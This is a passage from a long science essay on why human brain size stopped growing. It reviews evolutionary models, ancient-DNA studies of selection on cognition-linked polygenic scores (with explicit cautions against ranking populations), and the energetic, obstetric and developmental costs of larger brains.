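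Culture may still be implicit in the model. Human-sized brains evolved in it only when each new skill kept adding a good deal to a young female's energy supply, even after she had learned many others. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that a large stock of shared knowledge could have this effect, because there would always be something else worth learning.

### Brain growth as a by-product

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) reworks the model to follow the course of evolution as well as its end point. In this version, fertility depends only on the number of ovarian follicles close to ovulation, and the chance of survival is constant, so selection acts directly only on follicle number. Brain size still evolves from about 0.6 to 1.3 kg, because mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of mature follicles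 later in life. Development creates this link when food is hard to get and learning keeps bringing benefits, presumably because a more skilled adult has more energy for reproduction.

On this account, the large human brain is a by-product of selection for fertility. But that result is partly built into the model, since no simulated female dies from failing to outwit a predator, for example. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also distinguish direct selection from total selection, which includes a trait's effects through other traits. In the model, total selection on brain size is typically positive early on. The first premise of Algernon's law requires only this total effect, so the model does not refute it.

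In the model, the fitness landscape has no peak, because more follicles would always raise fitness. Evolution stops when the remaining genetic variation no longer leads toward more follicles. By then a slightly smaller brain would even raise fitness a little, but it doesn't evolve, because the model's genes control how energy is divided during growth and cannot change brain size without also changing other traits.

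The simulated histories are less convincing than their end points. In the run for *Homo habilis*, brain size swings between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before it settles. In the run for *Homo heidelbergensis*, brain size reaches its final value much earlier than in the fossil record.

### Whether culture makes intelligence more or less valuable

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) focuses on shared knowledge and simulates 50 groups over 200,000 generations. Individuals learn by themselves, from a parent or, later, from other adults, and brain size limits how much knowledge each can hold. A larger brain raises the risk of dying before reproduction, while knowledge lowers it. With no knowledge, the risk for a brain of size *b* is b²/10,000, or 25 percent at size 50 and 100 percent at size 100.

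Births depend on relative knowledge. Each survivor's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−φ(a − A)))

where *a* is the individual's knowledge, *A* is the group's average and φ sets how much the gap matters. At φ = 0 all survivors have the same chance. When φ is high, the most knowledgeable individuals have most of the children. Brains then grow quickly at first, but the group loses the variation that social learning needs, and it is more likely to die out. This model therefore combines relative selection on births with a survival cost that doesn't depend on rivals.

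Under a narrow set of conditions, including accurate copying and fairly evenly shared reproduction, brain size, knowledge and group size in the simulation drive each other upward. Larger brains hold more knowledge, knowledge supports larger groups, and larger groups have more knowledge to copy. The process can also stall. A child with a bigger brain than its parents needs energy for the extra tissue immediately but can't fill it with knowledge by copying them. If copying becomes less accurate or knowledge is lost, selection favors smaller brains again.

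Shared knowledge makes it more useful to be a good learner. A child who learns quickly gains more in a group that knows the uses of two hundred plants than in one that knows the uses of ten. But shared knowledge can make it less useful to work things out alone. If someone invents a better trap and the whole camp copies it within a month, the inventor eats better than before but no better than the neighbors. Cooperation had a similar effect in González-Forero and Gardner's model, where females grew less brain tissue because they could use their partners' skills.

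Whether culture favors intelligence depends largely on how hard the knowledge is to copy. Culture favors intelligence when a technique takes years and a good mind to learn, but partly replaces it when language, patient teaching and specialization make the same technique easy to acquire or unnecessary to learn. Culture could therefore have driven brain growth early on and later helped to end it, even if the disadvantages of a larger brain stayed the same. This sequence is conjecture, but it would explain how technology could keep improving after brains stopped growing.

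### One plateau, three explanations

Suppose average brain size rises from 1,000 to 1,400 ml and stays there.

Stabilizing selection explains it with an optimum of θ = 14. Relative selection can explain it with a lower optimum, θ = 12, if *b* is 0.02 and *k* is 0.01, because 12 + 0.02/0.01 = 14. Average fitness is then 0.98, so everyone is 2 percent worse off than if the whole population had stayed at 1,200 ml. Directional selection can also explain it if, perhaps, another 100 ml would always add 2 percent to fitness but every remaining variant that enlarges the brain also disturbs some other part of development and cancels the gain.

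That last case could equally count as a cost. The difference matters because an engineer might be able to separate two effects that no mutation ever separated. That case can't be a simple shortage of variants for brain size, since brain size is still heritable.

Counting children would not distinguish the stabilizing explanation from the relative one. With the numbers above, relative selection gives a person with 1,300 or 1,500 ml a fitness of 0.975, compared with 0.98 for the average person. Stabilizing selection, with a bell curve centered on 1,400 ml, could produce the same dip on both sides. Directional selection could in principle be told apart, because people whose brains were larger for non-genetic reasons would have more children, while those whose brains were larger for genetic reasons would not. Childhood nutrition would make this hard to see, because it affects both brain growth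 and fertility.

A better test is to vary the group around a person. Under relative selection, a person with a 1,400 ml brain who joins a group averaging 1,300 ml goes from a fitness of 0.98 to 1.00. Under the other two functions, the person's fitness stays the same. Moore and colleagues note that biologists can estimate such effects in wild populations by regressing each individual's fitness on its own trait and its opponents' traits. A negative effect of other people's intelligence would point to an arms race, and a positive one to shared knowledge or cooperation. Present-day foragers would be the obvious people to study, though a group with plenty of food might have both larger brains and more children.

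Population size is much less useful. As Kokko's example shows, limited food can hold numbers constant while one type replaces another, so a stable population of foragers would fit all three explanations. Ancient DNA can at least show whether variants associated with larger brains or higher test scores kept spreading after the plateau began. If they did, selection still had usable variation to act on. If they didn't, the population could have been at an optimum, or in an arms race that could not continue because the harms of further escalation outweighed the benefits.

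## What ancient and modern DNA shows about selection on cognition

In Europe and the Near East, genetic variants associated with higher test scores today kept spreading long after human brains had stopped getting bigger. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) compared the DNA of 15,836 people who lived there over the past 18,000 years with that of 6,438 living people. They looked for variants that had become steadily more or less common, and for groups of variants whose frequencies had shifted together.

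### Telling selection from migration

A genetic variant can become common without being useful, and in Europe this has usually happened through migration. Farmers from Anatolia (now in Turkey) spread across the continent after about 6500 BCE and largely displaced the hunter-gatherers. Herders from the Eurasian steppe followed in the Bronze Age. In *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe*, Le, Smith and colleagues (2022) estimated that 84 percent of later Neolithic farmers' ancestry was Anatolian. Any variant more common among the Anatolian farmers than among the hunter-gatherers therefore became more common in Europe, whether or not it was useful. Genetic drift, the random change in how common variants are, can also look like selection.

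Akbari's group dealt with both problems by fitting an equation to each of 9.7 million variants:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + st + g

Here *p* is the variant's frequency in a person's population, *t* is when that person lived, and α is a constant. The selection coefficient, *s*, is the proportional advantage the variant gives its carriers, and *g* is the part of the pattern due to ancestry and drift. The left side is the logarithm of the variant's odds. Steady selection changes it by the same amount every generation, so its plot over time is a straight line.

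The group estimated *g* by measuring how similar each person's genome was to everyone else's. Without selection, people with similar ancestry should carry a variant about equally often, whenever they lived. If knowing when someone lived still helps predict whether they carry the variant, selection is the likely reason.

The raw results contained far too many apparent cases of selection, so the group used data on traits in living people to set a stricter threshold. Variants with stronger signs of selection were more likely to affect some measured trait, until this likelihood leveled off. The group set the threshold at that point, and 479 places in the genome passed it. But directional selection accounted for only about 2 percent of all the change in variant frequencies.

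For traits that depend on thousands of variants, the group calculated each person's polygenic score and tested whether the average had changed over time by more than expected from ancestry. It also ran two other tests. One used only the direction of each variant's effect, and the other compared effects with selection coefficients across the genome.

The score for height had a highly significant trend that disappeared after the correction for ancestry. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* likewise links the height difference between northern and southern Europe to steppe ancestry rather than selection.

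### A slow rise in the scores

The scores for intelligence tests, income and schooling all rose. The table gives each change in units of that score's standard deviation among living people, with the standard error after the ± sign. The last column assumes 29 years per generation, or about 345 generations in 10,000 years.

| Polygenic score | Change per 10,000 years | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|
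| Intelligence tests | +0.74 ± 0.12 | +0.0021 |
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 | +0.0032 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 | +0.0018 |
| Light skin | +1.80 ± 0.10 | +0.0052 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 ± 0.13 | −0.0030 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 ± 0.12 | −0.0021 |

A rise of 0.002 standard deviations per generation requires very little selection. Children's scores equal, on average, the mean of their parents' scores, so the breeder's equation applies with a heritability of 1, and *S* is also about 0.002. A person one standard deviation above average would have raised about 0.2 percent more children than the average person, or 2.004 instead of 2. Researchers would need records of roughly a million people to detect that advantage in a single generation.

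The rise is harder to convert into IQ points. *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* reports that one such score explains about 5.2 percent of the variation in intelligence, a correlation of 0.23. Among living people, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations in the score therefore goes with a difference of about 2.5 IQ points. Nobody knows whether selection acted on intelligence itself. If it did, variants missing from the score would have shifted too, and the total change could have been several times larger.

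The score is nearly useless for estimating the IQ of an individual skeleton, though the same paper attempts this. The score explains 5.2 percent of the variation, so the typical error would be 14.6 points even for a living person, compared with 15 points for guessing the average every time.

The selection was spread thinly across the genome, and was usually too weak to detect at any single variant that affects the brain. Akbari's group had to remove between 449 and 1,056 regions before the signals for test scores, income and schooling lost significance, compared with 79 for skin color. The variants that individually showed clear selection contributed more than five times as much as expected to immune and blood traits, but not significantly more than expected to behavioral or psychiatric ones.

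Most of the rise also came before about 2,000 years ago, after which the trend in all three scores approached zero. The 0.74 figure therefore covers both a period of faster change and a nearly flat one. If the whole rise came in the first 8,000 years, the rate during that period was closer to 0.003 standard deviations per generation.

Variants that affect brain volume showed no trend in any of the three tests. That fits the plateau, but the tests could easily have missed a small change. The genetic correlation between brain volume and schooling is 0.26, so a rise of 0.63 in the schooling score would be expected to raise the brain-volume score by only about 0.16, hardly more than the standard error of the other estimates. The result is still evidence against strong selection for bigger brains in this period. If test performance did improve, the improvement probably came mostly from changes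 other than brain size.

### Whether the signal is an artifact

A study of living Europeans might link a variant to schooling only because the variant is common in regions with good schools. If the ancestry typical of those regions also became more common over time, the genetic score for schooling would rise without any selection. Akbari's group checked for this bias in the schooling results because schooling was the trait for which it had the largest studies.

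The first check used variants' effects on schooling measured in East Asians. The migration histories of East Asia and ancient West Eurasia are unrelated, so errors due to ancestry should not match between the two. The variants associated with more schooling in East Asians had still tended to become more common in West Eurasia. All three tests agreed, and the weakest had a P value of 0.00007, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about seven times in 100,000.

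The second check used effects measured within families, which family background and ancestry cannot distort. All three tests again indicated an increase, but the evidence was weaker (P = 0.015 to 0.029) because family studies are much smaller.

The East Asian check makes it hard to dismiss the schooling result as an accident of European migration. It supports the intelligence test result less directly, through the genetic correlation between schooling and test performance.

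### What selection was acting on

Akbari's group took the effects of these variants on intelligence test scores and household income from data on industrial societies. Neither measure existed in Neolithic Europe, and we don't know which trait helped the variants' carriers in the past.

The rise in the genetic score for schooling may not have been mainly cognitive. When the researchers split the score into a part related to cognitive performance and a part related to everything else that keeps people in school, both had risen, and the difference between the two increases was not significant. Patience or willingness to follow rules might have mattered as much as reasoning.

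Selection may have acted on metabolism rather than cognition. The variants that raised the three scores overlap heavily with those that lowered body fat and other risk factors for type 2 diabetes. Farming changed what people ate, so selection on metabolism could have raised the scores as a side effect. Selection on cognition could also have changed the metabolic traits, and the data do not settle which it was.

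A variant's effect can also depend on the society its carriers live in. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, argue that culture can hide, expose or even reverse a genetic effect. For example, a variant that helped the body use scarce iodine might raise test scores in a country without iodized salt but not in one that has it. The Broad Institute, a research center where several of Akbari's group work, warns in its announcement, *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, that the results "do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier."

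### Why the scores cannot rank populations

Such scores do not support ranking ancient or living populations by intelligence. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) reports that the writer Emil Kirkegaard declared, nine days after an early version of Akbari's study appeared, that hunter-gatherers had been much less intelligent than farmers. The study's test does not support that comparison, because it sets aside differences that follow ancestry, including those between farmers and hunter-gatherers, before looking for a trend.

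Comparing raw scores would not help either. Most variants in a score are markers that tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that causes the effect. The anthropologist John Hawks points out in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that these pairings differ between populations and have changed over time, so a score that works in modern Britain may mean little elsewhere. When Le and colleagues compared studies from Japan and Britain, more than 95 percent of the clearest variants affected a trait in the same direction, but the effect sizes had a correlation of only about 0.7. Over thousands of variants, small errors can add up to a large false difference between two populations. Even a perfect score would leave out the effects of schooling, nutrition and disease.

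### Other ancient-DNA studies

An earlier study, *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* (Kuijpers, Domínguez-Andrés and colleagues, 2022), found a similar rise with a cruder method. It calculated polygenic scores for 827 ancient and 250 modern Europeans. The scores for intelligence and schooling fell slightly before farming began and rose afterward. If that pattern is real, farming changed the direction of selection.

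But the evidence for it is weak. The largest jumps came between hunter-gatherers and early farmers, and between ancient and modern people. The first coincides with the arrival of the Anatolians, and Kuijpers and colleagues did not correct for ancestry. The second coincides with the switch from damaged ancient DNA to clean modern samples, which they accept could explain part of the difference.

*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also reports that a score for general cognition rose over time in 3,244 ancient West Eurasians, though a set of language-linked variants stayed level. All of these studies draw heavily on genomes that the geneticist David Reich's laboratory produced or compiled, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their samples were independent.

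There is much less evidence from other regions. Barton, Rohland and colleagues, in *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, tested about seven million variants in 1,862 ancient East Eurasians. Hawks reports that they used the same method as Akbari's group and identified 40 selected variants. *Directional Selection and Evolution of Polygenic Traits in Eastern Eurasia* (2025) reports rising scores for IQ and schooling in 1,245 ancient genomes. The sample is small for such a faint trend, so this finding deserves less weight than the East Asian check on Akbari's results.

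*Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) covered the widest area, with 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas. It tested physical traits and diseases, but not intelligence. Even in Europe, its method would detect only about half of the variants with a 2 percent selective advantage. That advantage is far larger than any common variant is likely to gain through its effect on test performance.

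Colbran and colleagues' results still conflict with Akbari's. Colbran's team found stabilizing selection on women's waist-to-hip ratio, both when they tested all regions together and when they tested Europe alone. The variants had stayed closer to the frequencies predicted from ancestry than expected by chance. Akbari's group found that the genetic score for waist-to-hip ratio had fallen by 0.76 standard deviations. The two teams disagree about type 2 diabetes in the same way. They may disagree because they used different sets of variants, but both traits overlap genetically with test scores.

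### Stabilizing selection and moving optima

Geneticists have other evidence that stabilizing selection shapes most polygenic traits. When a population is at its optimum, a variant's harm grows with the square of its effect on the trait, so variants with large effects should be rare.

Simons, Bullaughey and colleagues built a model on this assumption in *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* (2018) and found that it fitted the variants known to affect height and body mass index. Koch, Connally and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a wider range of traits and diseases in *Genetic association data are broadly consistent with stabilizing selection* (2024).

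This does not prove that intelligence itself had an optimum. Most variants affect several traits, and selection on any of them could keep a variant rare. Mutations that damage the brain would also stay rare if more intelligence were always better, but then nearly all the rare variants with large effects would lower test scores. Under stabilizing selection on intelligence, rare variants that raise scores should be about as common as those that lower them.

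Stabilizing selection is also compatible with the trends in ancient DNA, because an optimum can move. Akbari's group considers a variant that shifts a trait by 0.01 standard deviations. In a population at its optimum, the variant's selection coefficient is only about 0.0001, and its frequency takes at least 10,000 generations (290,000 years) to change much. If the optimum has just moved, selection depends on the variant's effect instead of the square of that effect, and the population reaches the new optimum in about 100 generations (2,900 years). A ten-thousand-year DNA record can therefore show a population adapting to a new optimum, but is too short to show stabilizing selection in a population already at its optimum.

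### Selection in living populations

In recent generations, selection on schooling-linked variants has reversed direction and become much faster. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) studied 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. Their average genetic score for schooling fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. People with high scores had fewer children and had them later, even among people with equal schooling.

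Assuming 29 years per generation, the Icelandic score fell by about 0.029 standard deviations per generation, roughly 16 times as fast as the ancient score rose. If that decline continued, it would undo a rise of 0.63 standard deviations in roughly 600 years. The two scores use different variants, so the comparison is approximate.

In *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, Beauchamp (2016) studied Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He estimated that selection was lowering the genetic tendency toward schooling by about a month and a half of education per generation. Actual schooling rose by far more over the twentieth century.

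In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, a study of about 410,000 people in Britain, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) found that people whose genetic scores predicted more education and higher earnings tended to have fewer children. The pattern reversed among those who became parents late. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui suggest that people who can earn more have fewer children because they give up more income when they take time to raise them.

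These results may not apply to foragers, who had no contraception or careers. But they show that selection on such variants can change direction within a few generations when society changes, even if the variants' effects on the brain stay the same.

### What this does to the idea of a settled optimum

The West Eurasian results make it unlikely that directional selection stopped producing growth because it had run out of useful variants. Thousands of variants associated with higher test scores were still available, and many became more common once selection favored them, without any obvious need for new mutations.

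The results are weaker evidence against the idea that foragers were at an optimum. Farming brought new diets, diseases and kinds of work, any of which could have changed the best value of whatever trait was under selection. But a population should catch up with a single shift in about 3,000 years, so if the rise really lasted several thousand years longer, the optimum probably kept moving. Relative selection could also explain the long rise, if larger and more unequal societies gave people more to gain from outdoing their neighbors.

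Either way, the findings are consistent with Algernon's law, because Akbari's group found only slight shifts in the frequency of many variants. A single common variant that greatly raised intelligence and spread without a drawback would be strong evidence against the law, but nobody has found one.

If the score had risen by 0.74 standard deviations every 10,000 years over the preceding million years, it would have gained 74 standard deviations, which is absurd. Selection must have been weaker, intermittent or often reversed during that period. Akbari's group reached a similar conclusion about the genome in general. If so many variants had been under steady selection for tens of thousands of years, living populations should differ completely at many of them. They differ completely at only a handful, so either selection keeps changing or the past 10,000 years were unusual.

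Genomes contain a few clues to older selection. *Enrichment of genetic markers of recent human evolution* (Srinivasan, Bettella and colleagues, 2018) examined regions where selection seems to have acted after our lineage split from the Neanderthals', 500,000 to 750,000 years ago. Variants in those regions contributed to differences in schooling and cognitive ability 2 to 3.5 times as much as expected. The evidence was only marginally significant, and the figure for height, 2.1, was about the same as that for general cognitive ability in the larger of two samples. The results also don't show whether selection raised or lowered intelligence.

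Reich considers the period between one and two million years ago the most important in human evolution, but accepts that we may never recover DNA that old. Ancient DNA from Africa, where our species arose, is scarce even for recent millennia, because DNA decays faster in warm climates.

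## The costs of a larger brain: energy, birth and childhood

If selection held human brain size at an optimum, foragers with slightly larger brains must have had fewer surviving children on average. Anthropologists have looked for the disadvantage in the energy a brain uses, the difficulty of passing a large head through the pelvis, and the long childhood that a large brain seems to need. They have measured some of these harms well, but have seldom measured their effect on the number of surviving children.

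### What a brain burns

An adult human brain uses about 20 watts, or roughly 400 kilocalories a day. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts this at 20 to 25 percent of the body's energy intake, though the brain makes up only 2 percent of the body's mass. Most of the energy goes to signaling. Kuzawa and Blair (2019), in *Is the Energy Demand of the Developing Brain Related to Lifetime Obesity*, attribute about half of it to the electrical pulses that neurons send.

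Children's brains use a much larger share of the body's energy. In *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues (2014) combined scans of the brain's glucose uptake with scans of its size, from birth to adulthood. The table compares their results with figures for other mammals from *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* and with estimates from *The atlas of StW 573*, which describes an *Australopithecus* skeleton from South Africa.

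| Whose brain | Share of the body's resting energy |
|---|---|
| Most mammals | 3–4% |
| *Australopithecus* (StW 573) | 6.0–7.5% |
| Monkeys and apes | about 8% |
| Chimpanzee | 9.7% |
| Human adult | 20–27% |
| Human newborn | 52.5% (boys), 59.8% (girls) |
| Human child at the peak, age 4–5 | 66.3% (boys), 65.0% (girls) |

Older estimates put the brain's share of the body's resting energy use at 87 percent at birth and 44 percent at age five. Kuzawa and Blair explain that researchers had assumed a gram of brain uses the same amount of energy at every age. A gram of a newborn's cortex takes up about 30 percent less glucose than a gram of an adult's. By early childhood it takes up twice as much as an adult's, because the connections between neurons are densest at that age.

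The glucose data came from only 29 children and 7 adults, and doctors had ordered the scans for medical reasons. But a separate study of blood flow to the brain found a similar peak. Glucose uptake would also overstate energy use if children's brains left much of the glucose unburned, but *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* found no evidence of this.

### What another 10 percent would cost

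Suppose a mutation enlarged the adult brain by 10 percent, or about 130 ml. In primates, the brain's energy use rises in proportion to its volume, according to *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, so this brain would need 22 watts instead of 20. Over a day, the extra 2 watts come to

2 J/s × 86,400 s = 172,800 J ≈ 41 kcal

That is about 10 grams of sugar, or 2 percent of a 2,000-kilocalorie diet. Among living people, an extra 130 ml of brain volume is associated with about 3 more IQ points.

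A forager who can get 41 more kilocalories by digging for a few more minutes loses almost nothing. The extra energy use matters when there is no more food to find. A fat reserve that would have kept someone alive for 50 days then lasts 49, which affects only people who would have died or recovered around that last day. If 5 percent of people starve before having children, and burning fat faster raises that to 5.1 percent, fitness falls by about 0.1 percent. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, selection can act on a difference that small, but it needs a couple of hundred thousand years. Selection would have favored three more IQ points if their benefits raised fitness by slightly more than 0.1 percent, which does not seem like much.

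A larger brain would be harder to feed in childhood than in adulthood. The brain's share of a child's daily energy needs peaks at about 43 percent, so a brain 10 percent larger would raise the child's total needs by about 4 percent. Small children also have smaller energy reserves than adults and depend on other people to feed them.

The brain's energy use is no longer a disadvantage for people with ample food, and some might benefit from a brain that uses more energy. Kuzawa and Blair propose that children whose brains use more energy gain less fat and so have a lower risk of obesity later. Almost nobody has measured how much brain energy use varies between children, so this remains a hypothesis.

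### How human ancestors paid for the brain they have

Our ancestors did find the energy for a brain three times the size of an ape's. A species can support a larger brain by taking in more energy or by using less for something else. Aiello and Wheeler (1995), in *The expensive-tissue hypothesis*, argued that humans used less for the gut. They found no significant correlation between relative brain size and relative resting metabolism in humans and other large-brained mammals, which seemed to rule out a higher energy intake. The gut and liver use as much energy as the brain, and the human gut is small for a primate of our size. Richer food that was easier to digest would have allowed the gut to shrink.

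Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested the idea that large brains require small guts by comparing relative brain and gut sizes in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. Navarrete dissected hundreds of animals and weighed their organs instead of relying on published weights, according to National Geographic's *Did humans trade guts for brains*. Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate* reports that the team found no correlation between relatively large brains and relatively small guts. Large-brained mammals do typically have less fat, as Potts (2011) pointed out in *Big brains explained*. This makes some sense, since fat and intelligence are both ways to survive a food shortage.

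Humans are an exception because they have both large brains and plenty of fat. In Medical Xpress' *No need to shrink guts to have a larger brain* (2011), Isler attributes this to our ancestors giving up daily climbing for efficient walking and, more importantly, sharing the care of children. An ape mother gets no help and can raise a child only every five to eight years.

The 2011 result removes the reason for thinking that human guts had to shrink, though they may still have shrunk. Evidence for such a trade-off within species is thin. Tsuboi, Shoji and colleagues (2016), in *Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, found that female pipefish with larger brains had less fat around their organs. Shirley Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis’ prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, looked for a similar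 trade-off in 70 young women of South Asian ancestry. They estimated that investment in the brain reduced both lean tissue and fat, but the margins of error were so wide that the true effect on either could have been zero or an increase.

Meanwhile, the premise that humans have an ordinary energy budget had turned out to be wrong. Pontzer, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history*, measured the daily energy use of humans and all the great apes. They gave their subjects water containing rare isotopes and used the rate at which the isotopes left the body to calculate how much carbon dioxide each subject produced. After accounting for body size and activity, they found that humans burned about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Much of the difference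 was in the energy used at rest.

That increase is larger than the extra energy the human brain needs. The shares and metabolic rates in *The atlas of StW 573* imply that a human brain uses about 420 kilocalories a day and a chimpanzee's about 130, a difference of 290. Hominins therefore seem to have taken in more energy as well as, or instead of, using less elsewhere in the body. It is hard to see why a lineage that found an extra 400 kilocalories could not have found another 41. But a body that uses more energy needs more food every day, even in bad years, and the unusually high body fat that Pontzer and colleagues also measured in humans may be a reserve for those years.

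### Whether birth limits the brain

The obstetric dilemma is the older explanation. In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn argued that walking upright had narrowed the pelvis while brain growth had enlarged the baby's head. On this account, human mothers avoid the conflict by giving birth early, before the head is too big. Human newborns do look less developed, with brains less than 30 percent of their adult size, compared with about 40 percent in newborn chimpanzees.

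Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues (2012), in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality*, argued that this comparison is misleading. (Altriciality is the helplessness of newborns.) The human percentage is low because the adult brain is large. Human pregnancy lasts 38 to 40 weeks, compared with 32 in chimpanzees, and is 37 days longer than expected for a primate of our body mass. A human newborn's brain is 47 percent larger than a newborn gorilla's. Human mothers seem to devote more resources to their offspring before birth than other apes do.

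Dunsworth and colleagues also calculated how big a human baby's head would be if its brain were as developed at birth as a chimpanzee's. The brain would measure 640 ml instead of 350 to 400 ml, and the head would be less than 3 cm wider. Some women already have a pelvis that much wider than average. In tests on 15 men and women, a wider pelvis did not make the hip muscles work harder during walking or running.

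One hypothesis is that the mother's metabolism limits the length of pregnancy. People can sustain an energy output of about 2 to 2.5 times their resting rate for long periods. Pregnant women reach twice their resting rate by the sixth month and stay there, while the fetus's needs keep growing exponentially. Under this hypothesis, labor begins when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can supply. Another month of pregnancy would probably exceed what she can sustain. After birth the baby grows more slowly, so she can meet its needs by nursing.

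Grunstra, Betti and colleagues (2023), in *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, replied that the evidence that wider hips don't make walking and running take more energy came from small samples. One sample consisted of young recreational runners, who were unlikely to have hips badly suited to running. When researchers reanalyzed the same data, they found that women with wider hips used slightly more energy to walk and run. Grunstra and colleagues also stressed that the muscles across the bottom of the pelvis, which have to hold up the organs of an upright animal, fail more often when the birth canal is wide.

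This model explains why births still go wrong after so much selection. The drawbacks of a wider birth canal increase gradually with its width, but fitness drops sharply if the canal is even slightly too narrow for the baby. Very wide canals would save a few women but impose those drawbacks on all of them. Average fitness in the model is therefore highest when canals are just wide enough for most babies, which always leaves some mothers with a canal too narrow for theirs.

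Genetic data support parts of both views. Xu, Kun and colleagues, in *The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* (2025), measured the pelvis in scans of 31,115 people in Britain and found 180 places in the genome that affect its proportions. Genetic variants for a narrower birth canal were associated with more emergency caesareans. A wider canal was associated with slower self-reported walking speed and more prolapse, in which pelvic organs slip out of place. The effects were modest, and the subjects were between 40 and 80 years old. No pelvic measurement was associated with the length of pregnancy, which counts against Washburn's idea that human babies are born early. Variants for a wide head also tended to occur with a wide birth canal, so evolution may have eased the conflict by matching the two.

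The size of the birth canal seems to matter more than its shape. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* (2026) reanalyzed two influential studies and found no robust link between pelvic shape and birth complications.

The metabolic and pelvic limits may have evolved together. In a study of 68 women, Wells, Shirley Bezerra and colleagues found that those with larger organs, more muscle and a higher resting metabolism also had larger pelvic dimensions (*Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co‐Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis*, 2026). If women who can nourish a larger fetus can generally also deliver one, neither limit need be much tighter than the other.

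Surgery has eased only the limit set by the pelvis. A caesarean lets the baby bypass it, and Grunstra and colleagues say modern obstetrics has relaxed this selection in rich countries, though obstructed labor still kills mothers and babies where care is scarce. Dunsworth and colleagues report that even well-fed women reach the metabolic ceiling, so if they are right, neither surgery nor extra food would allow a fetus to grow for much longer.

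### Language variants and difficult births

The most direct genetic evidence for a cost at birth comes from *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, which Casten, Koomar and colleagues published in April 2026. They studied stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast after our lineage split from that of chimpanzees but before it split from that of Neanderthals. These stretches make up less than 0.1 percent of the genome.

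In 350 American schoolchildren, a polygenic score for cognitive performance explained 3.7 percent of the variation in how well they repeated spoken sentences. Adding the 1,763 variants in the fast-changing regions raised this to 7.7 percent. These variants showed no link to nonverbal IQ. The results were weaker but in the same direction in larger samples, including 5,625 American children who recalled lists of words and 84,433 British adults who repeated strings of numbers.

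While the general cognitive score rose in ancient West Eurasians, the score from these regions stayed level for almost 20,000 years. Casten's group looked for a drawback that might have kept it from rising. Among the American children with birth records, those with higher scores tended to have more complicated births, with a correlation of 0.69. The regions also contain more variants linked to head size at birth than expected. The group concluded that balancing selection, which keeps two versions of a gene in a population, had preserved the variation because better language came with riskier births.

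The size of the correlation is unreliable. Casten and colleagues used a statistical method that combines many measurements into one score, weighting them to make the correlations as high as possible. If the true correlation were 0.69, fewer than two thousand variants would account for nearly half of the variation in birth complications. The researchers advise caution about the correlation's size and rely only on its direction.

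Even a real cost would not establish balancing selection. A variant should still spread or disappear, depending on whether its benefit or its cost is greater. For both versions to last, selection has to favor whichever is rarer, or people with one copy of each have to do best. The group found that people carried two different versions at these sites more often than at comparison sites, which fits the second possibility, but a high mutation rate could produce the same pattern. We would also see a level score if selection had not acted on these variants at all.

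If the trade-off is real, it applies to a small set of variants linked to language. Meanwhile the general score rose, so most variants that raise test performance probably did not cause serious harm at birth.

### A slow childhood

Birth limits the size of the newborn's brain more directly than the adult's. An adult brain is roughly 1,330 ml, and about 950 ml of that grows after birth. A mutation that added 130 ml entirely during childhood would make birth no harder. But caregivers would have to provide more food to support the extra tissue, at ages when the brain already uses most of the body's resting energy.

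Human children seem to meet the brain's energy needs by growing slowly. Kuzawa and colleagues found that weight gain slows as the brain's demand for glucose rises, is slowest at about the age when demand peaks, and speeds up again as demand falls. One of them, William Leonard, said in Northwestern University's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) that slow growth evolved "to free up fuel for our expensive, busy childhood brains."

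This evidence compares two average curves, drawn from different groups of children, and many things change between the ages of one and ten. Nobody has shown that an individual child whose brain uses more energy grows more slowly. Building new tissue takes only a few percent of a five-year-old's energy, so most of the energy saved by growing slowly must come from having a smaller body, which needs less energy to maintain.

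Growing more slowly raises the risk of dying before having children. Suppose 1 percent of young people die each year before becoming parents. A mutation that delays maturity by one year then reduces fitness by 1 percent, ten times as much as the extra starvation in the earlier example. A delay of five weeks would reduce fitness as much as the starvation did. If larger brains require longer childhoods, the delay in maturity may well have been a more serious obstacle to their evolution than the need for extra food.

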